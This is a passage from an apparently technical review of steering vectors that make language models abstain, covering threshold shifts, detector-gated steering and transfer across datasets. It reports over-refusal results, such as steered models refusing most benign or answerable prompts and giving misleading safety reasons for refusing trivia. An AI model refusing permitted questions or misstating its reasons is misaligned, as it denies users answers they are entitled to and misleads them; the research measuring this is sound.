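3. At that layer, choose the strength that changes the behaviour most while keeping the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.
4. Fix both settings and test them on new questions.

Raj ran this in both directions for seven behaviours and four models, which gave 56 cases at each limit. A setting passed if, on new questions, it still changed the behaviour and kept the accuracy loss within the limit.

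| Allowed loss of accuracy | Cases with a usable strength | Passed both tests on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, so most of the failures came from lost accuracy. Some of these failures may be due to the small number of test questions, because Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit.

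The limits also preserved accuracy only on the benchmarks that Raj used to choose the strength. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points. That estimate is noisy, since it comes from 64 questions and the drop was clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Still, it is a reason for caution in work on abstention, where a drop in accuracy on known questions after steering may mean that the model is refusing more of them or getting more of them wrong.

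### Keeping the settings on a new domain

Researchers usually choose the layer and strength using validation questions from the source domain. This works well when the test questions come from the same dataset. Across the 109 distinct settings that Raj fixed in advance, the probability of the target behaviour changed by an average of 12.5 points on validation questions and 12.4 points on new ones. Settings that worked better on one set also tended to work better on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.945.

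A new domain is a harder test, partly because the best layer can change. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) used directions in activation space to detect unanswerable questions, without steering, and chose the best layer separately for each of four datasets. These layers ranged from 16 to 20 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but from 20 to 34 in the 3-billion version. The results suggest that a late layer can work best on the source domain and fail elsewhere. For one dataset, the best layer in the 3-billion version was layer 34 of 36, but the direction from that layer did worse on two of the other three datasets than the model's own decisions about when to abstain. Directions built from the same dataset did transfer in the 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions, where the chosen layer was 18.

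The choice of layer can also depend on the answer format used to score the candidates. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) prompts the model to reply "unanswerable" when a passage doesn't contain the answer. It then adds each candidate direction in turn and selects the one that steers the model most strongly towards the first token of that word. A different layer might be better if the model has to say "I don't know" or choose a letter.

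Raj tested some fixed settings under both kinds of change. The hallucination vectors were built from pairs of answers, in which one makes something up and the other is factual or rejects a false premise. Raj applied these vectors to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and the effect was in the intended direction in seven of eight cases. The exception was the attempt to reduce hallucination in Qwen2.5. The model still chose between two given answers, as it had when Raj selected the settings.

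Steering was much harder on open-ended questions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average hallucination score was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so steering towards factual answers made hallucination slightly worse. Steering towards refusal didn't increase the refusal score, which was 2.62 without steering and 2.51 with it. Llama 3.1 also failed to finish some replies within 4,096 tokens. Raj used only 24 prompts per behaviour and did not check the judge against human ratings, but the results suggest that fixed settings may work better on a new dataset than on a new format.

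None of these vectors was built to make a model abstain when it lacks the knowledge to answer. No published study appears to have built a plain abstention vector from known and unknown questions, fixed its layer and strength, and then tested it on a different domain. Zhang and colleagues come close for ambiguous questions. They built vectors on each of two datasets, applied them to the other dataset using only a few neurons, and report that the vectors remained effective, but they don't specify in the main text how they set the strength for this test.

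The closest test with fixed settings is by Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They strengthen three features associated with abstaining and weaken three associated with answering. A gate makes the change larger when the abstention features are already active. For Qwen3.5-2B, they used synthetic maths problems to choose layer 15 and a strength of 1.0, then kept these settings when testing on parts of AbstentionBench.

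On three other sets of maths problems, steering increased abstention on unanswerable questions from 71.0% to 88.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.3% to 69.2%. On MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several passages, steering gave a slightly worse balance between answering and abstaining than no steering. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that the gap in the evidence becomes apparent only after the model has combined the facts, which would be too late for features measured at the end of the prompt to detect it. But the layer, strength or gate could also have been wrong for MuSiQue. Comparing the fixed settings with the best settings for that dataset would help show whether the direction doesn't transfer or the settings only need retuning.

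## Why one added vector raises refusals on answerable questions too

Retuning the strength of an abstention vector changes how often a model refuses, but may have little effect on which questions it refuses. Itai and colleagues found that adding their vector raised refusals of answerable questions too, even though they made the test questions the same way as the source data. A simple model of refusal explains why this happens and could be worse on a new domain.

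### A fixed vector moves the threshold

Suppose that a model's decision to refuse depends on a single score, calculated from its activations at the steered layer:

z(x) = w·h(x) + b

Here x is a question, h(x) is the activation it produces, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The model refuses when z is above 0. Adding a vector r at strength m gives:

z′(x) = w·(h(x) + m·r) + b = z(x) + m·(w·r)

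The added term, m·(w·r), doesn't depend on the question, so it raises every score by the same amount. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0 to −m·(w·r). If question A scored higher than question B before steering, it still does afterwards, so no steering strength can make the model refuse B and answer A.

For example, suppose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In the source domain, known questions average −2 and unknown ones average 0. In a new domain, the averages are −1 and −0.5. The table shows what happens when the same vector raises every score by 1.

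| | Source domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal rate without steering | 2% | 16% |
| Abstention recall without steering | 50% | 31% |
| Over-refusal rate with steering | 16% | 50% |
| Abstention recall with steering | 84% | 69% |

The vector raises the scores just as much in the new domain, but the model refuses half of the questions there that it could have answered. Changing the steering strength wouldn't solve the problem. Over-refusal in the new domain stays at 16% only without steering, which leaves recall at 31%. A shift of 1.5 raises recall to 84% but also raises over-refusal to 69%.

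Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, has a separate measure for each part of this problem. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It is 2 in the source domain and 0.5 in the new one, and steering changes neither. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the averages. The shift of 1 moves c from 1 to 0 in the source domain, which puts the threshold at the midpoint. In the new domain, the same shift moves c from 0.75 to −0.25, which is too far because it puts the threshold below the midpoint.

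Lowering the threshold can still help a model that almost never abstains, because its threshold may be much too high. The change could improve accuracy or F1 considerably, but that wouldn't be evidence that the model has become better at telling known questions from unknown ones.

### Where the argument can fail

In a real model, the later layers are nonlinear, so the refusal score is not a fixed weighted sum of the activations at one layer. For a small vector, the score changes by approximately m·(g(x)·r), where g(x) is the score's sensitivity to each number in the activation. Unlike w, g(x) can differ between questions. Steering improves the ranking if r raises the score more for unknown questions than for known ones, and worsens it if r does the opposite.

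Normalization is one source of such differences. Most language models rescale activations to a standard size before each layer, so a fixed vector has less influence on a question whose activation has a large norm. A very large vector may dominate every activation after rescaling, making the questions harder for later layers to distinguish. We should therefore expect d′ to fall at high strengths.

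*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) tests this fairly directly, though for a different decision, whether a model should call an external tool. On held-out examples, steering moved the criterion of two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, towards zero. Their d′ stayed within a few hundredths of its original value, and accuracy rose by about two points. These results are close to what the linear model predicts. However, the procedure for choosing the strength allowed only values that kept d′ on a tool-calling benchmark within 25% of its unsteered value, which excluded the strengths most likely to damage the ranking.

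*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers a vision-language model towards fear to make it more willing to label a hazard "Red". Steering lowered the model's threshold for answering "Red" (the criterion fell from 1.35 to −0.16), but it also made the model worse at distinguishing Red cases from others (d′ fell from 1.52 to 1.03). Under the usual assumption of normal distributions with equal variance, these figures imply that the model caught about 28% of Red cases before steering and 75% after, while false alarms rose from about 2% to 36%. If d′ had not changed, catching 75% would have produced only about 20% false alarms.

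The overall F1 score still rose by 0.174, because the unsteered model had chosen Red far too rarely. No intervention raised sensitivity (d′) by more than 0.10. The exact numbers are uncertain with only 65 test cases, but the result shows why researchers should report sensitivity separately from F1.

### Eleven refusal vectors with a similar trade-off

In the linear model, a vector r affects the score only through w·r. If w·r is twice as large for one vector as for another, the second needs twice the strength to have the same effect. Once researchers adjust the strengths to match, both vectors should give the same recall at each over-refusal rate.

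Even perpendicular vectors can both raise the refusal score. For example, if w is (1, 1), adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises the score by 1 per unit of strength.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, built 11 vectors from different kinds of refusal. Some came from harmful requests, such as requests for hate speech or help with crimes. Others came from incomplete requests, requests for things the model can't do, and questions that treat the model as human. They built each vector from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 benign ones.

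The vectors for different categories pointed in clearly different directions. Cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to zero. Vectors built from different samples of the same category had an average cosine of at least 0.95, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between categories.

Joad and colleagues then steered three models with each vector, using 100 harmful and 100 benign test prompts. In their main comparison, almost every vector made the models refuse nearly everything. We can learn little about the trade-off from this, because any two vectors give the same results once a model refuses every prompt. Their results at lower strengths are more useful, and the table shows settings in Gemma 2 9B with similar over-refusal rates.

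| Kind of request used to build the vector | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Treating the model as human | 60 | 100% | 66% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 60 | 95% | 69% |
| No determinate answer | 60 | 98% | 71% |

The last three vectors needed about twice the strength of the first two, but had a similar trade-off. Comparing all 11 vectors at a strength of 30 would have been misleading, because over-refusal at that strength ranged from 38% to 82%. This fits the linear prediction well, at least at these fairly high refusal rates.

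Comparisons with the unsteered model are harder to interpret because its refusal rates are uncertain. Joad and colleagues chose the test prompts so that the unsteered models would refuse half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones, but the equivalent results for a Llama model list unsteered rates of 44% and 26%. Gemma's unsteered rates therefore probably weren't both 50% either. With even the weakest steering, Gemma refused 89% to 97% of harmful prompts and 20% to 29% of benign ones. If both rates had started at 50%, a threshold shift alone couldn't explain these results, because it can't raise one rate and lower the other. Comparisons between vectors don't depend on the unsteered rates.

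The experiment is also mostly about safety. The team looked for the smallest steering strength that made a model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts while keeping refusals of benign prompts below a chosen limit. The test prompts were either harmful or benign, and none of the 11 categories consisted of factual questions that the model couldn't answer. The results suggest that different abstention vectors would also share a trade-off on known and unknown questions, but it could be much worse than the one for harmful and benign prompts, depending on how well the model's refusal score separates known from unknown questions.

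The choice of vector did affect the reasons the models gave for refusing. Joad and colleagues had a language model classify the refusals that each vector produced on 25 harmful prompts. With Gemma, the vector from questions that treat the model as human always produced refusals about the model's limitations, while 88% of refusals from the crime vector cited safety or ethics. With Llama, safety was the most common explanation for both vectors. A vector could therefore raise measured abstention on trivia questions while making the model give users a misleading reason, and a judge that checks only for abstention would not detect this.

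### Whether ignorance and safety refusals share a direction

If a model used the same direction to decline questions it can't answer and to refuse harmful requests, an abstention vector would probably make it more cautious about both. Researchers disagree about how similar the two directions are. Son and colleagues conclude that they share a large common component, while Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, concludes that the two behaviours don't depend on the same dominant direction. Itai and colleagues find a small overlap.

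| | Models | How the prompts were matched | Layers compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models | Within each vector and between the two | The layer with the highest cosine | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Aaliyan | Llama 3.1 8B | Contrastive pairs for each behaviour | Average over all layers | 0.049 |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Within each vector only | Layer 19 for ignorance, layer 17 for harm | 0.19 |

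The choice of layer explains some of the disagreement. Son and colleagues report the layer where the two directions are most alike, a quarter to halfway through each model. Itai and colleagues compare the vectors with the largest effects, which come from different layers, and a direction's representation can change between layers. But layer choice can't explain most of the disagreement, because the highest cosine Aaliyan found at any layer of Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.183.

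The choice of model can't explain the difference in cosines either. On the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, Son and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.71 and Aaliyan measured 0.12, although they again chose their layers differently.

The prompts are a more likely explanation. Suppose each vector consists of a shared refusal component of length a and other content of length b. If the other content in the two vectors is unrelated, the cosine between them is:

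cosine = a² / (a² + b²)

With a shared component of length 1, the cosine is about 0.75 if the other content has length 0.58, but 0.19 if it has length 2.06. Two experiments with the same shared component could therefore produce very different cosines just because the prompts in one had more unrelated differences.

Itai and colleagues match the two sides of each pair but build the two vectors from very different pairs. Their ignorance vector contrasts factual questions that use fictional names with ones that use real names. Their safety vector contrasts harmful instructions, such as picking a lock, with harmless ones, such as planning meals. Many of the differences within one kind of pair don't occur in the other, which should lower the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

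Son and colleagues match all four prompts in each set. In one set, two prompts ask for the phone numbers of a fictional character and a real person in the user's apartment building. Their answerable versions ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office. Matching the prompts removes many irrelevant differences, but both answerable versions also replace a person with an institution. If that change affects the activations, it will appear in both vectors and raise their cosine similarity even though it has nothing to do with refusal.

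The topics may also raise the cosine between the two vectors. The 20 categories include access to personal data, cybersecurity abuse and fraud, so a model might refuse some of the prompts meant to test ignorance partly for safety reasons. Son and colleagues also filtered their sets by whether the models refused, which makes a general tendency to refuse more prominent in both vectors. They found a similar cosine, 0.76, in a newer Qwen model with 125 matched sets based on another dataset. The original result is therefore less likely to be an accident of its prompts, but this doesn't show whether the similarity comes from the matching or from a shared refusal mechanism.

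The evidence supports some overlap, but there is probably no single correct figure for its size. Two vectors with a low cosine can also still have overlapping effects. In Itai and colleagues' experiments, the ignorance and safety vectors had a cosine of 0.19, yet steering along either one changed abstention in the other category. Son and colleagues found that adding either of their vectors generally increased refusals of both kinds of answerable prompt. The linear model would predict these effects if both vectors raise a common refusal score.

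The overlap also matters for building an ignorance detector. Son and colleagues trained classifiers to separate refused prompts from their answerable versions. Those trained on safety refusals were 80% to 86% accurate on ignorance refusals, but those trained on ignorance refusals were only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. A classifier can therefore do fairly well on questions about unknown things without having learned anything specific to missing knowledge, perhaps by detecting only that the model is about to refuse.

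### Steering only when a detector signals ignorance

To change the ranking in the linear model, the size of the shift has to depend on the question. One way to do this is to add the vector only when a detector judges that the model lacks the answer:

h′(x) = h(x) + m·s(x)·r

Here s(x) is 1 if the detector flags the question and 0 otherwise. The vector raises only the scores of flagged questions, so an unknown question can now score higher than a known one that was previously above it. Training can also build this dependence into the weights by using different target activations for known and unknown questions.

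The method can only be as selective as its detector. The next table shows the example's new domain, where a fixed vector performed badly, with 3 added to the refusal score of every question the detector flags. The calculation assumes that whether a question is flagged is unrelated to its refusal score, both among known questions and among unknown ones.

| Questions the detector flags | Over-refusal rate | Abstention recall | Recall of a fixed vector at the same over-refusal rate |
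|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of unknown, 10% of known | 24% | 86% | 42% |
| 40% of unknown, 30% of known | 40% | 58% | 60% |

Gating with the better detector gives about twice the recall a fixed vector could achieve at the same rate of refusals on answerable questions, while gating with the worse one gives no benefit. If a detector has the first row's accuracy in the source domain but the second row's in a new domain, gated steering will fail to transfer, even if the vector works equally well in both.

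Some models contain information that could help detect unanswerable questions but has little influence on whether they abstain. In a 2026 experiment, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B separated the answerable from the unanswerable questions in SelfAware with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of its accuracies on the two groups). The model itself abstained on 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and about 27% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions were no better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

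A fixed vector would be particularly unhelpful here. If refusal scores followed normal distributions with the same spread, a shift that raised abstention from 24% to 84% on unanswerable questions would also raise it from 27% to 86% on answerable ones. Steering only when the probe flags a question could work far better, at least on this dataset.

On average, the unanswerable questions that the model answered lay slightly further towards the unanswerable side of the activation space than those on which it abstained, so a weak signal doesn't seem to explain why it answered so many. The model's activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions, but its replies didn't reflect that separation.

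There are good reasons to doubt that this probe would work as well elsewhere. Its training and test questions came from the same dataset, and Kamiński and colleagues found that wording alone largely separates the answerable questions in it from the unanswerable ones. SelfAware's unanswerable questions are also ones that nobody can answer, so high accuracy on them doesn't show that a probe can recognize when a question depends on an obscure fact the model never learned.

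If a detector were 97% accurate on new questions, a developer might not need steering, because the system could return "I don't know" whenever the detector flagged a question. Steering is more useful when the detector is uncertain, because the model can express some doubt and still offer an answer.

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses steering in this way. The paper distinguishes verbal uncertainty, the doubt a reply expresses, from semantic uncertainty, the model's uncertainty about the answer's meaning. A model that confidently names a different mayor each time it is asked has low verbal uncertainty but high semantic uncertainty.

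To measure semantic uncertainty, they sample several answers, group those with the same meaning and calculate the entropy:

H = −Σ p_i · ln(p_i)

Here p_i is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers name Jane Austen, H is 0. If ten answers name seven different mayors, three of them twice and four once, H is about 1.9.

Ji and colleagues use a large Llama model to score the verbal uncertainty of each reply. Their vector is the difference in mean activations between questions that receive doubtful replies and questions that receive confident ones. Adding the vector makes replies more doubtful. Their method uses it to bring verbal uncertainty closer to semantic uncertainty, so the steered model should express more doubt when its sampled answers disagree.

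They tested the method on three collections of short factual questions. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results before and after steering, as shares of all questions.

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% → 21.2% | 71.3% → 70.6% | 5.4% → 8.2% |
| Natural Questions | 40.2% → 32.7% | 50.7% → 47.7% | 9.1% → 19.6% |
| PopQA | 33.7% → 23.2% | 23.5% → 21.0% | 42.8% → 55.8% |

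On Natural Questions, wrong answers fell by about 19% and correct answers by 6%. On PopQA, they fell by 31% and 11%. The method was clearly better than refusing at random, though it still withheld some correct answers. By comparison, moving Kumaran and colleagues' fixed confidence vector from one extreme to the other reduced wrong answers by about two-thirds and correct ones by about 60%. The models, question formats and amounts of steering were different, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods, but it illustrates the advantage of making the intervention depend on the question.

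Ji and colleagues report an average reduction of about 30% in confident hallucinations across their experiments. That reduction also includes wrong answers that the model still gives but now hedges, which are better than confident wrong answers but aren't abstentions. For Llama, the average share of wrong answers of any kind fell from 32.4% to 25.7%, a reduction of about 21%.

The vectors transferred well between the three datasets. One built from TriviaQA could both raise and lower verbal uncertainty on Natural Questions and PopQA, and vectors from different datasets were very similar from the middle layers onwards. All three datasets use short factual questions, though, so these results don't show whether the vectors transfer to other question formats.

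Detection was less consistent. Ji and colleagues combined verbal and semantic uncertainty to predict hallucinations. For Llama, the AUROC was 0.80 on TriviaQA, 0.76 on PopQA and 0.66 on Natural Questions. Measuring semantic uncertainty requires sampling many answers, which takes a lot of compute, so they also trained a probe to estimate it from the question alone. With the probe's estimate, the AUROC on Natural Questions was only 0.57, barely above chance. A developer who used the detector with this probe to control steering on Natural Questions would often add the vector to the wrong questions.

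Semantic uncertainty can also fail to show that a model doesn't know an answer. If the model gives the same wrong mayor every time, the entropy is 0, just as it is when the model correctly names Jane Austen every time. Stronger steering wouldn't help with such a question, because the detector would never trigger it.

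## How abstention vectors perform on new domains and question formats

An abstention vector transfers to new questions as a detector if questions the model should decline still score higher on it than questions the model should answer. It transfers as a control if adding it makes the model decline the right questions without refusing many more of the others. A vector that works as a detector may not work as a control. In the linear model of refusal, for example, adding a vector raises every question's refusal score by the same amount, even if the vector separates the new questions perfectly.

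Published tests on new domains mostly measure detection. Itai and colleagues didn't test their vectors on other kinds of questions, and Kumaran and colleagues tested theirs only on multiple-choice questions from the dataset they derived it from.

### Features that respond to unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that separate known from unknown entities of several types. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Google's Gemma 2 models complete statements about them. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. All the entities are real, so the features can't just separate real names from invented ones, though the unknown entities are probably more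 obscure.

The team used sparse autoencoders to split the activation at the last token of each name into features. For each feature j and entity type t, they subtracted the share of known entities on which the feature was active from the share of unknown ones:

s(j, t) = f_unknown(j, t) − f_known(j, t)

They then chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest:

chosen feature = argmax over j of [min over t of s(j, t)]

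Suppose one feature scores 0.9 on players, films and cities but 0.1 on songs, while another scores 0.5 on all four. This rule picks the second. The most general features were in the middle layers.

Because the rule uses all four types, none of them is a held-out domain. Choosing a feature on three types and checking it on the fourth would have tested transfer better. The team also gives examples with names of other things, such as companies and imaginary places, but doesn't report how often the features responded correctly to them.

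The closest test to a held-out one used 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. The table shows how often each feature was active on the song titles.

| Model | Unknown-entity feature | Known-entity feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |

The features responded in the right direction, but the unknown-entity feature missed almost half of the songs in both Gemma models. Some of the titles may have been in the training data, which would make the feature look worse than it is. Although these particular songs were new, songs were one of the entity types used to select the feature.

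Ferrando and colleagues found negligible correlations between the features' activity and token probability on ordinary web pages. They checked this because unfamiliar names are also hard to predict from the words before them, so the features might have been responding to any improbable text.

To test whether the unknown-entity direction controls refusals, they added it to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. On 100 questions about unknown entities, refusals rose to almost 100% for every entity type. Removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. They had found the direction in the base model using unfinished statements, so the effect transferred to a chat model and to questions. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

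However, a model that refused every question would also score 100% on this test, because the Gemma questions were all about unknown entities. In one example, the steered model refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Llama already refused many questions about unknown entities, so the team also tested it on known ones. Steering increased refusals there too. The experiment is good evidence that the feature influences refusal in all four types, but it doesn't show that steering makes the model refuse the right questions.

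The steering was also very strong, although it changed only a few tokens. The added vector was about twice as long as a typical activation, whereas the strongest one in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment was 6% as long. When asked where a player called Leo Barnhorst was born, the model without steering made up an answer, Berlin. At a strength of 200, it said it had no access to such information. At 500, which is within the range used in the main experiment, it called him a professional soccer player.

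Steering may work partly by making facts harder to retrieve. Models retrieve facts about a name using attention heads, which move information from one token to another. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, adding the unknown-entity direction reduced the heads' attention to the name. In Gemma 2 9B, the chosen feature reduced this attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons. If retrieval is part of the mechanism, a steered model that doesn't refuse might still give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly without steering.

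Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature in a Gemma chat model that predicts wrong answers before the model gives them. Its AUROC was 0.73 on questions about films, cities and songs. They left out players because the model refused almost all of those questions. They again required the feature to work across types, so the result is evidence for a fairly general detector but not for transfer to a new type.

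### Detecting unanswerable questions across four datasets

In 2025, Heindrich and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to detect unanswerable questions. Lavi, Milo and Geva report in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* that these features worked on the training dataset but generalized inconsistently to new data. Lavi and colleagues instead use an ordinary difference in means and test it across datasets much more thoroughly.

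They studied Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on four passage-based datasets:

- SQuAD 2.0 has Wikipedia passages and unanswerable questions that look plausible.
- RepLiQA has documents written for the benchmark, so the model can't answer from memory.
- Natural Questions, in the version they used, pairs each unanswerable question with a paragraph from the right Wikipedia article that doesn't contain the answer.
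- MuSiQue's unanswerable questions come with similar but wrong passages in place of some of the necessary ones.

They sampled 4,000 questions from each dataset, half of them answerable, and used 1,200 to build directions, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing. They computed a candidate direction at every layer and at each token between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. To choose among the candidates, they used the steering test described earlier. If p is the steered model's probability of beginning its reply with "un", for "unanswerable", the score of a direction is the average over the validation questions of:

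ln p − ln(1 − p)

This average includes both answerable and unanswerable questions, so a direction scores higher if it increases abstention, even on questions the model should answer. The chosen layers were near the middle of both models.

To detect unanswerable questions, Lavi and colleagues leave the activations unchanged and flag any question that scores above a threshold along the chosen direction. They set the threshold using the source dataset's validation questions.

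This method and a logistic regression classifier trained on the same model's activations both did better than prompting the model, even when the prompt told it to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. On the dataset used to build its direction, this method did slightly worse than the classifier. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, was 83.7 in Llama and 82.4 in Gemma, compared with 86.5 and 87.8 for the classifier.

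On other datasets, the direction usually did better than the classifier. Its average macro F1 was 1.8 to 11.9 points higher on SQuAD, RepLiQA and Natural Questions, but 8.4 to 12.2 points lower on MuSiQue.

Recall on unanswerable questions makes the direction look more robust because it doesn't count the answerable questions that a detector flags by mistake. The direction's recall fell by an average of only 7.4 points on new datasets, compared with 30.2 for the classifier. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3 8B, with the threshold from the source dataset and with a new one set on the target dataset's validation questions.

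| Built from → tested on | Unanswerable flagged, source threshold | Answerable flagged, source threshold | Unanswerable flagged, new threshold | Answerable flagged, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD → SQuAD | 80.3% | 14.8% | – | – |
| SQuAD → RepLiQA | 90.5% | 7.1% | 92.0% | 9.1% |
| SQuAD → MuSiQue | 97.9% | 83.6% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| MuSiQue → MuSiQue | 77.8% | 23.5% | – | – |
| MuSiQue → SQuAD | 18.5% | 0.4% | 78.1% | 13.0% |
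| Natural Questions → MuSiQue | 96.0% | 71.8% | 95.8% | 70.7% |

The SQuAD direction flagged 84% of the answerable questions in MuSiQue with its original threshold, but with a new one it was about as accurate there as the direction built from MuSiQue. The MuSiQue direction flagged almost nothing on SQuAD until the team changed its threshold. Both directions still ranked the questions well, but scores from the two datasets fell in different ranges.

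Changing the threshold doesn't always help. In Llama, the direction from Natural Questions still flagged most of MuSiQue's answerable questions. The Natural Questions direction worked much better on MuSiQue in Gemma, where it flagged 74.3% of unanswerable questions and 26.0% of answerable ones.

A direction built from another dataset and given a new threshold came, on average, within 2.6% of one built from the target dataset. It was significantly more accurate than the classifier in 11 of 12 dataset combinations in Llama and 10 of 12 in Gemma. With its original threshold, it was better in 7 of 12 in each model. The classifier seems to have kept its original threshold in both comparisons, so some of the direction's advantage may come from the use of labelled questions from the new dataset.

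For gated steering, the threshold matters as much as the ranking. Using both the direction and the threshold from SQuAD would steer the model towards abstaining on five out of six answerable MuSiQue questions. A few hundred labelled questions from the new domain would probably be enough to avoid this, but the domain would then no longer be fully held out.

Some of the apparent errors come from problems with the data. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 errors on SQuAD and Natural Questions and attributed 53 to the direction. Another 26 had wrong labels, and the rest had problems such as unclear grammar or a missing document title.

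### From passages to questions nobody can answer

Lavi and colleagues also applied the four directions to SelfAware and CREPE. SelfAware's unanswerable questions include ones with no scientific consensus and ones with subjective or philosophical answers. CREPE contains questions from online forums, and some of these questions make false assumptions. Both datasets differ from the passage-based ones in source, format and reason for abstaining, so this is a much larger shift than moving from one passage-based dataset to another.

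| Tested on | F1 with source threshold | F1 with new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | 46.0 to 56.7 | 71.3 to 78.7 |
| CREPE | 35.6 to 46.0 | 59.1 to 61.9 |

The ranges cover directions from all four datasets. RepLiQA's direction did best on SelfAware, scoring 78.7, and MuSiQue's did worst on both SelfAware and CREPE. With a new threshold, transfer to SelfAware was fairly good, but transfer to CREPE was weak, perhaps because the model can detect a false assumption only if it has the relevant knowledge.

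The SelfAware result calls for some caution because Kamiński and colleagues found that the wording of its questions is nearly enough to predict the labels. A direction built from passages can't have learned SelfAware's wording directly, but it could still respond to a style common among the unanswerable questions. These six datasets cover information missing from a passage, false assumptions, and questions with no agreed answer. None of them tests whether a direction can identify facts that the model never learned.

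### Steering with the same directions

Adding the directions was much less selective than using them for detection. Averaged over both models and all four passage-based datasets, the results were:

| Steering strength | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Abstention on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

Lavi and colleagues found that abstention rose sharply on both kinds of question as the strength increased. At a strength of 2, the models refused nearly everything. The directions therefore strongly affect whether the model abstains but, as the linear model predicts, adding them to every question isn't selective.

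They steered with each direction only on questions from its own dataset, and measured the effect on the validation split they had also used to choose the direction. The evidence for transfer between datasets is therefore only about detection, not steering. CASAL, which trains a layer to imitate steering, was tested across datasets, but it changes the model's weights.

The missing experiment would be easy to run because, in Llama, the method selected layer 16 and the same token position for all four datasets. Researchers could add the SQuAD direction to MuSiQue questions, at a strength chosen on SQuAD, and record abstention on answerable and unanswerable questions. Abstention would probably rise, since each direction works strongly on its own dataset. The more useful result would be how much abstention on answerable questions rose along with abstention on unanswerable ones.

 

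### Unanswerable questions about images

Hasanov and colleagues' gated feature steering worked as a way to control abstention on new maths problems but not on MuSiQue. On one of the three maths test sets, steering raised abstention on unanswerable problems from 54.2% to 80.2% but lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 80.9% to 74.3%. On average, it did only slightly better than simply rejecting answers to which the model gave a low probability, with 88.2% abstention and 69.2% accuracy against 84.9% and 68.9%.

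Lavi and colleagues could detect most unanswerable MuSiQue questions from activations recorded before the reply, so the information was already present in their models. This doesn't fit so well with Hasanov and colleagues' suggestion that the gap in MuSiQue's evidence becomes apparent too late. Lavi and colleagues' models were much larger than the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that Hasanov and colleagues steered, which may explain the difference. Alternatively, the features chosen on maths problems may have been the wrong ones for MuSiQue.

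Most of their experiments used LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a model that answers questions about images. They chose features using GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, and made some questions unanswerable in four ways:

- pairing the question with a different image
- asking about an object that isn't in the image
- adding a false assumption
- removing the correct answer from the options

They used only questions that the unsteered model handled correctly, so the features reflect cases where it actually abstained or answered. They then tested the features on two other benchmarks. Both use multiple choice with an option to abstain, as GQA did in their setup, so the format hardly changes across the datasets.

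On UNK-VQA, steering increased abstention on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3% and reduced accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of these two rates rose from 35.2 to 38.7. The team chose the layer and strength using UNK-VQA's own validation questions, so this result tests only whether the features transfer, not the settings.

They also tried adding a constant to the model's score for the "Unanswerable" option, which is a pure threshold shift. The comparison depends on the size of the constant:

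| Method | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Constant of 1 | 31.2% | 43.3% |
| Feature steering, strength 5 | 31.5% | 50.3% |
| Constant of 2 | 29.4% | 53.8% |
| Feature steering, strength 7 | 29.5% | 54.4% |

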